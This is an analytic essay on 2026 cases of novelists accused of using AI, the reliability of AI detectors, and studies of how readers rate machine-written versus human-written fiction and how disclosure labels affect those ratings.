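In late July Jerry Falade had a deal worth more than $2 million with Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a second book. According to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the novel was part of a 14-way auction and was due out in 2028. Falade was also receiving offers for foreign and film rights when his agents withdrew the book.

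In their email to publishers, the agents praised the novel and stopped short of accusing him, but said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

It is less clear who first suspected Falade. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says detection tools raised the suspicion and Minotaur cancelled the contract. But an AI wrote that summary, which misspells Falade's name, and the other accounts say the agents withdrew the book. Another entry, OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), says Falade denies using AI and alleges racial bias.

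The agents' wording puts the burden of proof on the author. The deal ended because the agents could not show how Falade wrote the novel, and nobody had to show that an LLM wrote it. A publisher has some reason to ask for this proof, because American copyright protects only what a person wrote, and a publisher that pays $2 million for a machine's prose might be unable to stop others from copying it. But an author who wrote every word could also be unable to show how they wrote it.

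### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien was born in Haiti and lives in Quebec. Boréal, a Quebec publisher, published his first novel, whose title means "It was this or die". The book was Boréal's greatest success since the company was founded in 1963, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (2026). The Paris publisher Grasset released it in France on August 19. On September 2 the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, put it on a first list of sixteen novels.

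Later that month an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Expose your Claude") accused Orélien of having written almost the whole book with AI. An analysis by the AI detector Pangram backed the accusation. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the detector's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty. Journalists retested the prose and found old plagiarism. Orélien denied using AI. He called the affair a racist campaign, according to Chauvin's *Rentrée littéraire 2026* (2026).

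On September 25 the Académie took the novel off its list, saying it was in all likelihood very largely the product of an AI. The Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, later defended the decision in an interview with the French radio station RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). He said everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used, and also mentioned the plagiarism.

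Agreement among detectors is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Companies train their detectors on similar examples, so a human text that misleads one may well mislead another. With independent errors, two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of human texts would both flag only one human text in 40,000. Running the same detector again adds almost no evidence.

Boréal suspended promotion of the book in September but kept selling it. On October 21, the publisher announced that new evidence indicated AI had been used in writing the novel, although Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he had used none. It said it would neither reprint the novel nor publish him again, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026).

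The new evidence came from the metadata of the novel's files, the information that programs store with a document besides its text. Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* that this metadata does not establish exactly what the AI did. A chatbot might leave a trace whether it wrote a chapter or only corrected the spelling in one. The metadata therefore supports Boréal's claim that Orélien used AI at some stage much better than it supports the Académie's claim that AI wrote most of the book.

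In RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), Orélien still says he wrote the novel himself. He has admitted copying passages in a short story from 2012 and an opinion piece from 2013, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026), a news item on a writing-software site. That may reasonably make people less willing to take his word, but he wrote both pieces long before chatbots could have helped.

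French readers kept buying the book. By the end of September it had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout comment il a été écrit* (2026). The headline quotes the opinion that nobody cares how a good book was written. Some buyers may have agreed, but others may have wanted to judge for themselves or heard of the book because of the scandal.

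### *Wild Horse Country* and the value of drafts

In November Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*, after her agent reportedly dropped it. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research that show she wrote it herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

Drafts are better evidence than a detector's score in one respect, because they concern how the author wrote that particular book. Their strength depends on how hard they would be to fake. An LLM can turn a finished chapter into several rougher versions in minutes, so a folder of files proves little by itself. Handwritten pages take more work to fake, and a version the author emailed to a friend two years earlier is harder still, because the friend has a dated copy. Even good drafts can't rule out AI use, since an author can write three versions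 by hand and have a chatbot polish the fourth.

Missing drafts are also weak evidence of AI use. Some novelists overwrite one file for years and throw away their notes, with no reason to expect that anyone will ask for proof.

Drafts could settle a case like Ballard's more easily than one like Mertens's. Ballard says somebody else added the AI text, so one earlier version without it would strongly support her account. Mertens says her book contains no AI text, so her drafts would have to cover all of it.

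### Scanning every manuscript

A publisher could run a detector on every manuscript it receives instead of waiting for readers or anonymous accounts to raise suspicions. Suppose it gets 5,000 manuscripts a year and an LLM wrote 1% of them, or 50. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 45 correctly and about 25 wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged manuscripts would be human-written. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, close to what researchers measured for Pangram on old web pages, the detector would wrongly flag about one manuscript every two years.

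It therefore matters a lot whether that lower error rate also holds for new fiction, since novelists may have picked up phrases from chatbots. The rate may be different again for French fiction, and none of the large tests has a published error rate for French fiction alone.

A detector that mistakes an author's style for AI writing will do so at every publisher that uses it, so an author wrongly rejected by one of them may not be helped by trying another. If all 14 bidders in an auction ran the same program and got the same result, they would have only one piece of evidence.

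The longer a novel is, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag at least one passage. Suppose a publisher divides an 80,000-word novel into 200 passages and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human passages. If errors are independent, a novel written entirely by a person has a 63% chance of having at least one passage flagged. A publisher who treats any flagged passage as proof of AI use would therefore reject most human novels of this length. If the detector flags most of the passages, random error is a very unlikely explanation, but an unusual style or an editor's heavy use of AI could still be responsible.

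Public accusations need even more caution when nobody knows how many books the accuser tested. Someone who runs 500 human-written novels through a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate should expect two or three false hits. If the accuser posts only those, the public sees alarming scores without learning how many other novels the detector cleared.

An author's drafts matter most when the detector is unreliable. In the example of 5,000 manuscripts, the 0.5% false positive rate makes the odds that a flagged manuscript is machine-written about 1.8 to 1. Suppose that 80% of honest authors can produce convincing drafts, compared with 20% of those who used an LLM. These shares are guesses. Convincing drafts would cut the odds to about 0.45 to 1, so the author would more likely than not be honest. Without them, the odds would rise to about 7 to 1, but about one in eight of the accused authors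 would still be innocent. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the odds would begin at about 90 to 1, and convincing drafts would lower them only to about 23 to 1.

A clean scan also does little to rule out text from a model fine-tuned on an author's books, so scanning will mostly catch people who paste in ordinary chatbot prose.

### How readers accuse books

Readers were the first to suspect *Shy Girl*, and other readers make similar accusations that journalists don't notice. Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, measured how often Amazon reviewers do this in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* In one week around the start of March 2026, he collected reviews of 78 bestsellers from eight categories, three of which were about AI. He focused on the 863 reviews that gave one to three stars.

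OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. A second model scored a sample and nearly always agreed. Dibia also checked all the accusing reviews himself without seeing the scores.

The model counted 38 accusations, or 4.4% of the critical reviews. The share was highest for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews (35.1%) made the accusation, all about three titles. In the other categories it ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening. Two of the 38 reviews did not mention AI authorship, and the table gives the main reason in each of the other 36.

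| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The style of the prose | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible traces, such as AI images or chatbot formatting | 4 |
| An author who does not seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A style unlike the author's earlier books | 1 |

Most of these reasons are complaints about quality that a bad human writer could also provoke. Reviewers who cited poor writing took grammatical mistakes and weak editing as signs of AI, whereas Russell's expert readers took small mistakes as signs of a human. Visible traces and invented authors are stronger evidence. Reviewers of gardening books pointed to pictures of the wrong plants and to coloring book drawings with mistakes an artist would be unlikely to make.

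At least two of the accusations were false, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019. The study counted 223 critical reviews of books from before 2023, so about 0.9% of those reviews made a false accusation. About 5% of the critical reviews of newer books accused the book of AI use. The share may be higher because some of the newer books did contain AI text, or because reviewers are quicker to suspect a recent book. Some reviews of the older books were also written before ChatGPT existed, which lowers the share for those books. The 0.9% estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only two accusations.

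A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its flaws. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% for books on gardening, history and self-help. Reading about AI may prime people to suspect it, or books about AI may be more likely to contain AI text. Dibia's data cannot separate these explanations. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

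The study cannot show whether any particular accusation was right, because nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the books. It also does not measure how many readers suspect AI use. Dibia collected the critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and added extra one-star reviews, so the 4.4% figure describes the most visible complaints. It leaves out readers who suspected AI but still gave the book five stars.

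He found no sign that accusations hurt a book's position on the bestseller lists. But he looked only at books already on those lists, so his sample would miss any book that lost its readers because of an accusation. The most frequently accused book, a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT, averaged 4.1 stars over more than 4,600 ratings, even though half of its 18 critical reviews accused it of being AI-written.

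An accusation made by several people is more convincing if they noticed different things, as the five expert readers of magazine articles did. Eight of the books had at least two accusers, and for four of those, someone cited concrete evidence such as an invented author. But reviewers can read one another's comments, so a second accusation may only repeat the first.

### What publishers now ask of authors

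Hachette requires authors to submit original work and disclose whether they used AI, according to Briefly's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*. Amazon has asked self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated content since September 2023. It relies on their honesty, and it did not show customers the answers when Dibia wrote his study. The chair of the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents told Publishers Weekly that everyone in the process, including publishers and agents, should be open about the AI tools they use.

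A publisher can turn disclosure into a warranty, a contractual promise that the author did not use AI or used it only in stated ways. A warranty settles who bears the cost if the promise is false, but a publisher that wants its money back still has to rely on detectors, files or a confession to show that it was. Orélien had given Boréal his word several times, and the dispute still depended on metadata.

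Authors may also break such a promise without knowing it. If Ballard's account is accurate, she could have truthfully declared that she used no AI herself and still submitted a manuscript full of AI-written text. A rule that covers the whole process would have to bind freelance editors and translators too. It would also need to define which uses count, because authors may disagree about whether they should declare using a grammar checker or discussing the plot with a chatbot.

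Asking for drafts, by contrast, reveals editors' changes, because the versions differ, but it favors writers who happen to keep everything. The requirement is much fairer if publishers announce it before an author starts writing than if they raise it after an auction. It might become less useful over time, since anyone planning to cheat would know to prepare a set of drafts.

Falade and Orélien both say that racism played a part in the accusations against them. That could be true even if detectors were equally accurate for all groups, because people choose which books to test. If accusers mostly scan novels by Black authors, they will mostly expose Black authors, even if the detector never makes a mistake. Nobody seems to have counted whose books accusers test, so the claim remains unresolved.

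Publishers could scan every manuscript on the same terms instead of choosing which ones to check. But a manuscript that already looks suspicious is more likely to be machine-written than one picked at random, so scanning them all would make a larger share of the accusations false.

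## Poems and stories judged with and without the author's name

The novelists accused in 2026 lost contracts and a prize nomination because AI might have written their books, even though readers had liked some of those books. Researchers have measured both how much readers like a text and how much they mind where it came from, mostly with poems and very short stories. Ordinary readers often like machine writing slightly better than human writing when they aren't told who wrote it, but they usually rate a text lower when its label names an AI.

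### Poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran the best-known blind test. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, half by human poets and half by ChatGPT, and asked who had written them, according to Scimex's *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, which reprints the publisher's press release. Readers were right 46.6% of the time, a figure that the journalist Max Read discusses in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*

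Readers gave more than 16,000 verdicts and were right 46.6% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be bad luck unless their mistakes were strongly correlated. They must have noticed some difference between the poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But they didn't notice much, since swapping every answer would have made them right only 53.4% of the time.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, another that an AI had, and the third nothing. The third group preferred the AI's poems. According to Nature Asia, the group told that an AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the qualities than the group told that people had, regardless of who had written them.

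Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. A comment under Read's essay recalls a similar result from the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and they preferred the mediocre ones to the difficult ones. If so, readers' preference for easy anonymous poems is much older than ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* is the computer scientist Ernest Davis's 2024 reply to Porter and Machery. He could be right about the poems even though the ratings fairly record what these readers enjoyed.

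### Short stories

In August 2026 Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a larger study of fiction in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

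The AI stories scored higher on average, and so did stories that readers believed a person had written. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labeled as human-written got the best ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, describes two further studies in which 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each, doing no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not. This fits the earlier evidence that specialists are poor judges unless they also know machine prose.

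Six stories is a small sample. If authorship made no difference, the three AI stories would still take the top three places one time in 20, however many people rated them. A different choice of human stories might have reversed the result.

Smaller tests mostly agree. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence and three other established authors competed with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. Readers of Lawrence's blog rated eight stories of about 350 words. They could not reliably tell which stories were the AI's, and they liked those better, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite*. For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) had 20 people in Milan compare two stories by GPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia. The AI's stories came out slightly ahead,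 but with so few readers the difference could be due to chance.

### The *New York Times* quiz

On March 9, 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the *New York Times* published the quiz "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", which asked readers to choose the passage they liked better in each of five pairs of short passages. The human passages included work by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan. For each pair, the journalists had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, John Tures says the quiz's results showed that people usually picked the AI's passage.

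The newspaper feature was good, but it was not an experiment. Anyone who saw the headline could take part, so the participants do not represent any particular population. Five pairs are too few to compare two kinds of writing, and the AI chose the human passages as well as writing its own. In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger mleddy (2026) thought some of the human passages were weak and one was so familiar that any reader of modern American poetry would recognize it.

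The format also favored the AI. The human passages were excerpts from longer works, whereas Claude wrote its passages to stand alone. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) says such short extracts don't need sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones will favor people for now. Mauk, in *A simple question about AI and art*, objects that nobody goes to a bookstore for a paragraph. He would rather ask whether readers would choose a whole book by an imitation McCarthy over one by McCarthy.

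The quiz was even less informative about an individual reader's taste, because someone with no preference would have a 50 percent chance of choosing the human passage at least three times out of five. According to a comment on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a LessWrong essay about the quiz, the closing message told readers who had preferred the human passages that they were either sharply attuned to great writing or lucky guessers. A preference can't be a lucky guess, so this wording implies that the quiz tested whether readers could spot the AI. Some people took it that way, including Tures, who writes that he got "60 percent right".

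### Which readers prefer the machine's version

Not all blind tests favor the AI. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that the results conflict because different readers value different things. They combined five existing collections of ratings, in which 101 readers judged a total of 1,471 stories and film synopses. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, coherence and changes of mood. They then trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, and examined which features each model relied on.

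The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly ordinary readers, cared about readability and rich vocabulary. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, variety of expression and the story's emotional course. Chatbots are very good at writing readable prose, so they would please the first group more easily.

However, the experts and ordinary readers in these collections judged different texts. Critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* or with synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron, while business students read synopses by average writers. The readers' apparent tastes may partly reflect what the researchers gave them to read. In the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, both groups judged the same passages. Before fine-tuning, general readers slightly preferred the AI's prose and experts mostly rejected it, so their tastes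 do seem to differ.

Wang and colleagues' annotators were good at recognizing machine text, though they did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they could not clearly identify its source. They may have liked human texts because they recognized them as human. But text that is easy to recognize as a machine's may also be worse, and readers could dislike it for that reason alone.

### The disclosure penalty

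Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans studied how disclosing AI's role in a text affects its ratings, in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosure lowered ratings of the same text by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

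Three of the experiments tested whether readers would judge writing less harshly if a person had used the AI as a tool. They did not, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The researchers tested this with both award-winning human stories and machine-written ones. Berg's team also asked participants how human, effortful and emotionally deep the writing seemed. Perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings.

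*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early preprint from the team, suggested that the penalty for poems came mainly from those written in the first person. That would be plausible, since a first-person poem seems to describe someone's experience. But changing the perspective did not reliably reduce the penalty in the later experiments, so the early finding may have been chance or particular to those poems. The label also accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the preprint's ratings, and disagreement among readers was far larger than the label's effect. A penalty that small can still turn up in nearly every large experiment.

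*People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) found that people rated a story poorly if they thought an AI had written it, whether or not one had. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that when readers learned that an AI had generated content for the writer, they rated both essays and stories lower and often disagreed more about a text.

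Haverals and Martin (2025) compared people with language models as judges of literary style in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the version that better matched the named style. A third saw no author labels, a third saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

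| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Language models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed a human prejudice from their training data. Post-training might have strengthened it, but the experiment can't separate the two influences. Anyone who has a language model grade stories should hide the authors' names from it.

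The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of the 13.7 points may come from respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin tested other wordings of the label only on the models.

### Does the label matter because of effort?

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two cheerful stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one, credited to "J. Taylor" (described as an American writer of short fiction), to Claude, or to no one. The analysis included 254 participants, who rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author.

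The AI label therefore lowered scores by about 4%, close to the 6.2% in Berg's experiments. With about 80 people per group, the difference between the two labels has a margin of error of more than 0.4 points, so the data are consistent with a drop of 6.2%, a drop twice as large or a small increase. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 points reliably would take about 800 people per group. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect effects of this size, and its results don't contradict those of the larger experiments. The low score when no author was named is harder to explain, although it may also be due to chance.

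The study also excluded 43 of its 300 recruits because they could not remember who the author was supposed to be. About one reader in seven had therefore ignored or forgotten a line printed directly above the story. Many of those excluded had read one of the two stories under J. Taylor's name. Excluding people for a reason that depends on the label can distort a comparison between labels, and it is hard to tell in which direction.

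The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story took to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes with no author and 6 minutes for Claude. Todasco and Cesare wanted to test the effort heuristic, the tendency to value a work more when we believe it took more time and labor. Participants who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.29), including among those who knew that Claude was the author.

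That correlation does not establish that perceived effort causes enjoyment, because people who enjoy a story may conclude that it took a long time to write. The results for one of the two stories, "The Endless Summer", fit the effort explanation poorly. By the study's estimate, the lower perceived effort should have cut enjoyment of Claude's version by about one point, but readers enjoyed it as much under Claude's name as under J. Taylor's. For the estimate to hold, the AI label would have to offset that loss by raising enjoyment about one point in some other way. It seems more likely that perceived effort matters less than the correlation suggests. For the other story, "Firefly Summer", the AI label went with lower enjoyment, by about the amount the estimate predicts.

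An experiment could settle this by telling people that one AI story took five seconds and another took a person forty hours of prompting and revision. Todasco and Cesare recommend something similar. Berg's experiments give reason to doubt that knowing about the human effort would improve people's judgments much, since readers judged work that a person made with AI as a tool just as harshly as work made by AI alone.

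People who liked AI were much more willing to recommend the story with Claude's name on it, while people who disliked AI preferred to recommend J. Taylor's. The average penalty could therefore be close to zero even if some readers have a strong dislike, and the average in any study will depend on how many of those readers it recruits.

### Ratings, money and time

Readers give up nothing by rating a story lower, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, a discussion paper from the IZA labor economics institute, tested whether people also give up less for a story labeled as AI-written. They recruited 654 Americans in December 2024 and told them about Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. All the participants read a story GPT-4 had written in his style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the others could reasonably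 assume that Brown had.

The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do, to read the ending. They then drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid that price and got the ending. This encouraged honest answers, because bidding too high or too low could only hurt the bidder.

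Participants who knew that AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less worthy of a top literary journal. But they offered almost as much money for its ending (about 18 cents in both groups, a difference of 0.2 cents) and nearly the same amount of work, and they spent only about 2% less time reading. About 37% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing. These people rated the AI story half a standard deviation lower but still offered no less for its ending.

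Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may not predict what people will pay, but their experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to. In their data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a loss of only about 1.3 cents. They could rule out only losses larger than 0.18 standard deviations, which is between two and three cents if offers had a standard deviation of about 15 cents. A loss as small as the lower ratings predict could easily have gone unnoticed.

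Abel and Johnson point out that the participants were also halfway through a story they wanted to see finished. A bookstore customer decides before reading anything, often in front of other people, so a reader who pays to finish an AI story in private might still never pick up a novel with an AI's name on the cover.

### Messages from a person

The penalty looks larger when readers judge a person instead of a story. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email. One group learned nothing about who wrote the messages, one believed a person did, one believed an AI did, and one knew only that it could be either. Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that people who knew an AI had written the message found the sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed a person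 had written it found the same words genuine and thoughtful.

People who were told nothing about how the message was written judged the sender as favorably as those who believed a person had written it. Even people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious, although they were slightly more forgiving once they knew the sender had used AI. So people who use AI lose some of their reputation only when they admit it.

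In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 Japanese participants read several kinds of text by GPT-4o and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that an AI had written or edited some percentage of the sentences, a figure chosen at random, and asked them to rate the author again. The second time, they usually rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing, such as thank-you letters, and fell less among readers who knew more about AI. Asking the same person twice makes the purpose of the question obvious, which may have exaggerated the changes.

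This comparison helps explain why the label tests differ. An apology is supposed to show that the sender cares, and having a chatbot write it defeats that purpose. Readers don't expect the same of a 200-word story about summer by an unknown J. Taylor, so they lose little on learning that J. Taylor is Claude. They lose more when a label replaces a celebrated writer with an AI than when it replaces a stranger. Readers can also hardly overlook the difference between a human label and an AI label when they see the two side by side, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

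### Are blind preference tests really identification tests?

Read argues that readers in a blind test first guess from the style which passage a person wrote, then prefer that one because they want to read human writing. People usually assume instead that readers compare the two passages and choose the one they like better. The label tests show that readers favor work they believe is human, and the poem experiment shows that their guesses can be backwards. On this account, an AI wins a blind test because readers mistake its clean prose for a person's, and the test measures how well they identify machine writing rather than what they like.

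This fits the *Times* quiz better than it fits any of the experiments. Everyone who took the quiz knew that AI wrote one passage in each pair, and the closing messages rewarded people for choosing the human one. Wang and colleagues' finding also fits, since their annotators preferred human text less consistently when they could not tell where it came from.

As a general explanation, this has trouble accounting for the size of the effects. Guesses about authorship can favor the AI only if readers take its text for human more often than not. Readers who always prefer the text they take for human, but guess right only half the time, will choose the AI's text half the time. Sears and Weisberg's participants guessed at chance level, yet other participants rated the AI stories higher. The same reasoning holds if some readers are skilled and others systematically wrong, as long as the two groups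 cancel out.

Readers were slightly more likely to take the AI's poem for the human one. Their accuracy on single poems was 46.6%, so by the calculation used earlier for pairs of texts, they would make this mistake in about 55% of pairs. If they cared only about authorship, they would prefer the AI's poem equally often. But when Haverals and Martin told people who had written each version, they chose the one with the human label only about 57% of the time. A bias of that size, combined with these guesses, would put the AI less than one percentage point above an even split.

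Haverals and Martin's figures also allow a more direct test of whether readers preferred GPT-4's version because they mistook it for a person's. Readers chose it 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% of the time when they were swapped. The human label helped Queneau's version in the first group and GPT-4's in the second, so averaging the two results cancels the effect of the labels and leaves GPT-4 with 54.7%. That is almost the same as its 55.3% in the group without labels. If readers had preferred GPT-4's version because of that mistake, its lead should have disappeared when they no longer had to guess.

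Labels also failed to remove the AI's lead in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, which used both labels on both kinds of story. Haverals and Martin never mentioned AI to the group without labels. Those readers might have suspected it anyway, but Zhu and Molnar's participants did not suspect AI unless someone raised the possibility. The preference is unlikely to depend on readers guessing that AI wrote a text, because most never make that guess.

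These experiments don't completely refute Read. Some readers may not have believed the labels, in which case averaging would not cancel their private guesses. Haverals and Martin asked readers which version matched a style better, which is similar to asking which they preferred, but not the same. A reader could find GPT-4's Cockney more typical and Queneau's funnier. Read's explanation may also hold for experienced readers even if it fails for ordinary ones. Chakrabarty's experts rejected prompted machine prose but accepted fine-tuned imitations that lacked the usual chatbot style. They may have rejected the prompted prose because they recognized it as a machine's, or because they disliked its clichés.

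Asking readers for both a preference and a guess would not separate these possibilities, because people may guess that a person wrote a passage because they like it. Researchers would need to change readers' guesses and see whether their preferences also change. They could train a random half of the readers with feedback on their guesses, as Milička, Marklová and colleagues did with Czech texts, and then ask everyone which of several new, unlabeled passages they liked better. If Read is right, the trained readers should move towards the human passages. None of these studies ran this experiment, which would also be a first test of his forecast that taste will shift towards rougher prose as readers learn to associate polish with machines.

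## Writers who change their style so as not to sound like a machine

Some writers now avoid features of good prose because readers associate them with chatbots. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people who are rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because AI detectors can flag polished human writing. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) describes learning to use the em dash from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well* and hearing for the past year that it makes posts sound like AI. Miranda replies that a dash points to AI only if the writer didn't use dashes before. That test works well for an editor who knows someone's earlier work, but a stranger reading one post has nothing to compare it with. In *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, a writer for the McGill Office for Science and Society was flattered at first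 that ChatGPT's style resembled their own, but began to worry when teachers and reviewers started using detectors.

Hale (2026), in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, reports a survey by Use.AI in which 39% of respondents said they change how they write so as not to sound like AI. About a third said they would stop supporting somebody who used AI without saying so. In a June 2026 survey of 921 American workers by Omni Calculator, however, nearly one in three said they catch themselves writing in an "AI style" without using an AI tool, according to HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'*.

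### AI;DR

Readers who suspect that a machine wrote a text can refuse to read it. The abbreviation "AI;DR" ("AI; didn't read") adapts "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze (2026) traces it in *AI;DR* to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer applied it to the long public resignation letter of a safety researcher at Anthropic. Two days later, a blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. The blogger asked why anyone should bother to read what nobody bothered to write. Furze thinks the term took so long to spread because it is useful only once readers suspect machine writing everywhere.

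"AI;DR" adapts "TL;DR", the complaint that a text takes too long to read, into a complaint that nobody put in the work of writing it, so readers need not read it. The rule ignores how the writer used the model. Someone may give a chatbot their own notes, reject most of its suggestions and rewrite the rest, but none of that work shows on the page. Furze compares this to a 1990s experiment in which people tapped out well-known tunes and expected half of their listeners to recognize them, but the listeners got only 3 out of 120.

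A reader who skips posts that seem machine-written will also skip many that people wrote. Suppose that machines wrote 30% of the posts in a feed, and that a reader suspects 60% of those and 40% of the others, which is about as well as ordinary readers do in experiments. This reader would skip 46% of the posts, and people would have written about three fifths of the skipped ones. The reader loses almost nothing by these mistakes, because there is always something else to read. But the writers lose a reader, so they have a reason to avoid sounding like a machine even though most readers are poor judges.

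Avoiding machine text altogether is harder. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says she tries not to read any but often receives some without knowing it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people stop reading because they suspect AI. Abel and Johnson's participants offered almost as much for the ending of a story they knew to be AI-written, so people may say "AI;DR" more often than they act on it.

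### Five editors in a row

If writers drop whatever chatbots overuse, and chatbots then learn from the result, writers will have to find something else to change. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, simulates this cycle. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words. Five people edited each article in turn, each starting from the previous person's version. The 105 editors were native English speakers, recruited online, who agreed not to use AI.

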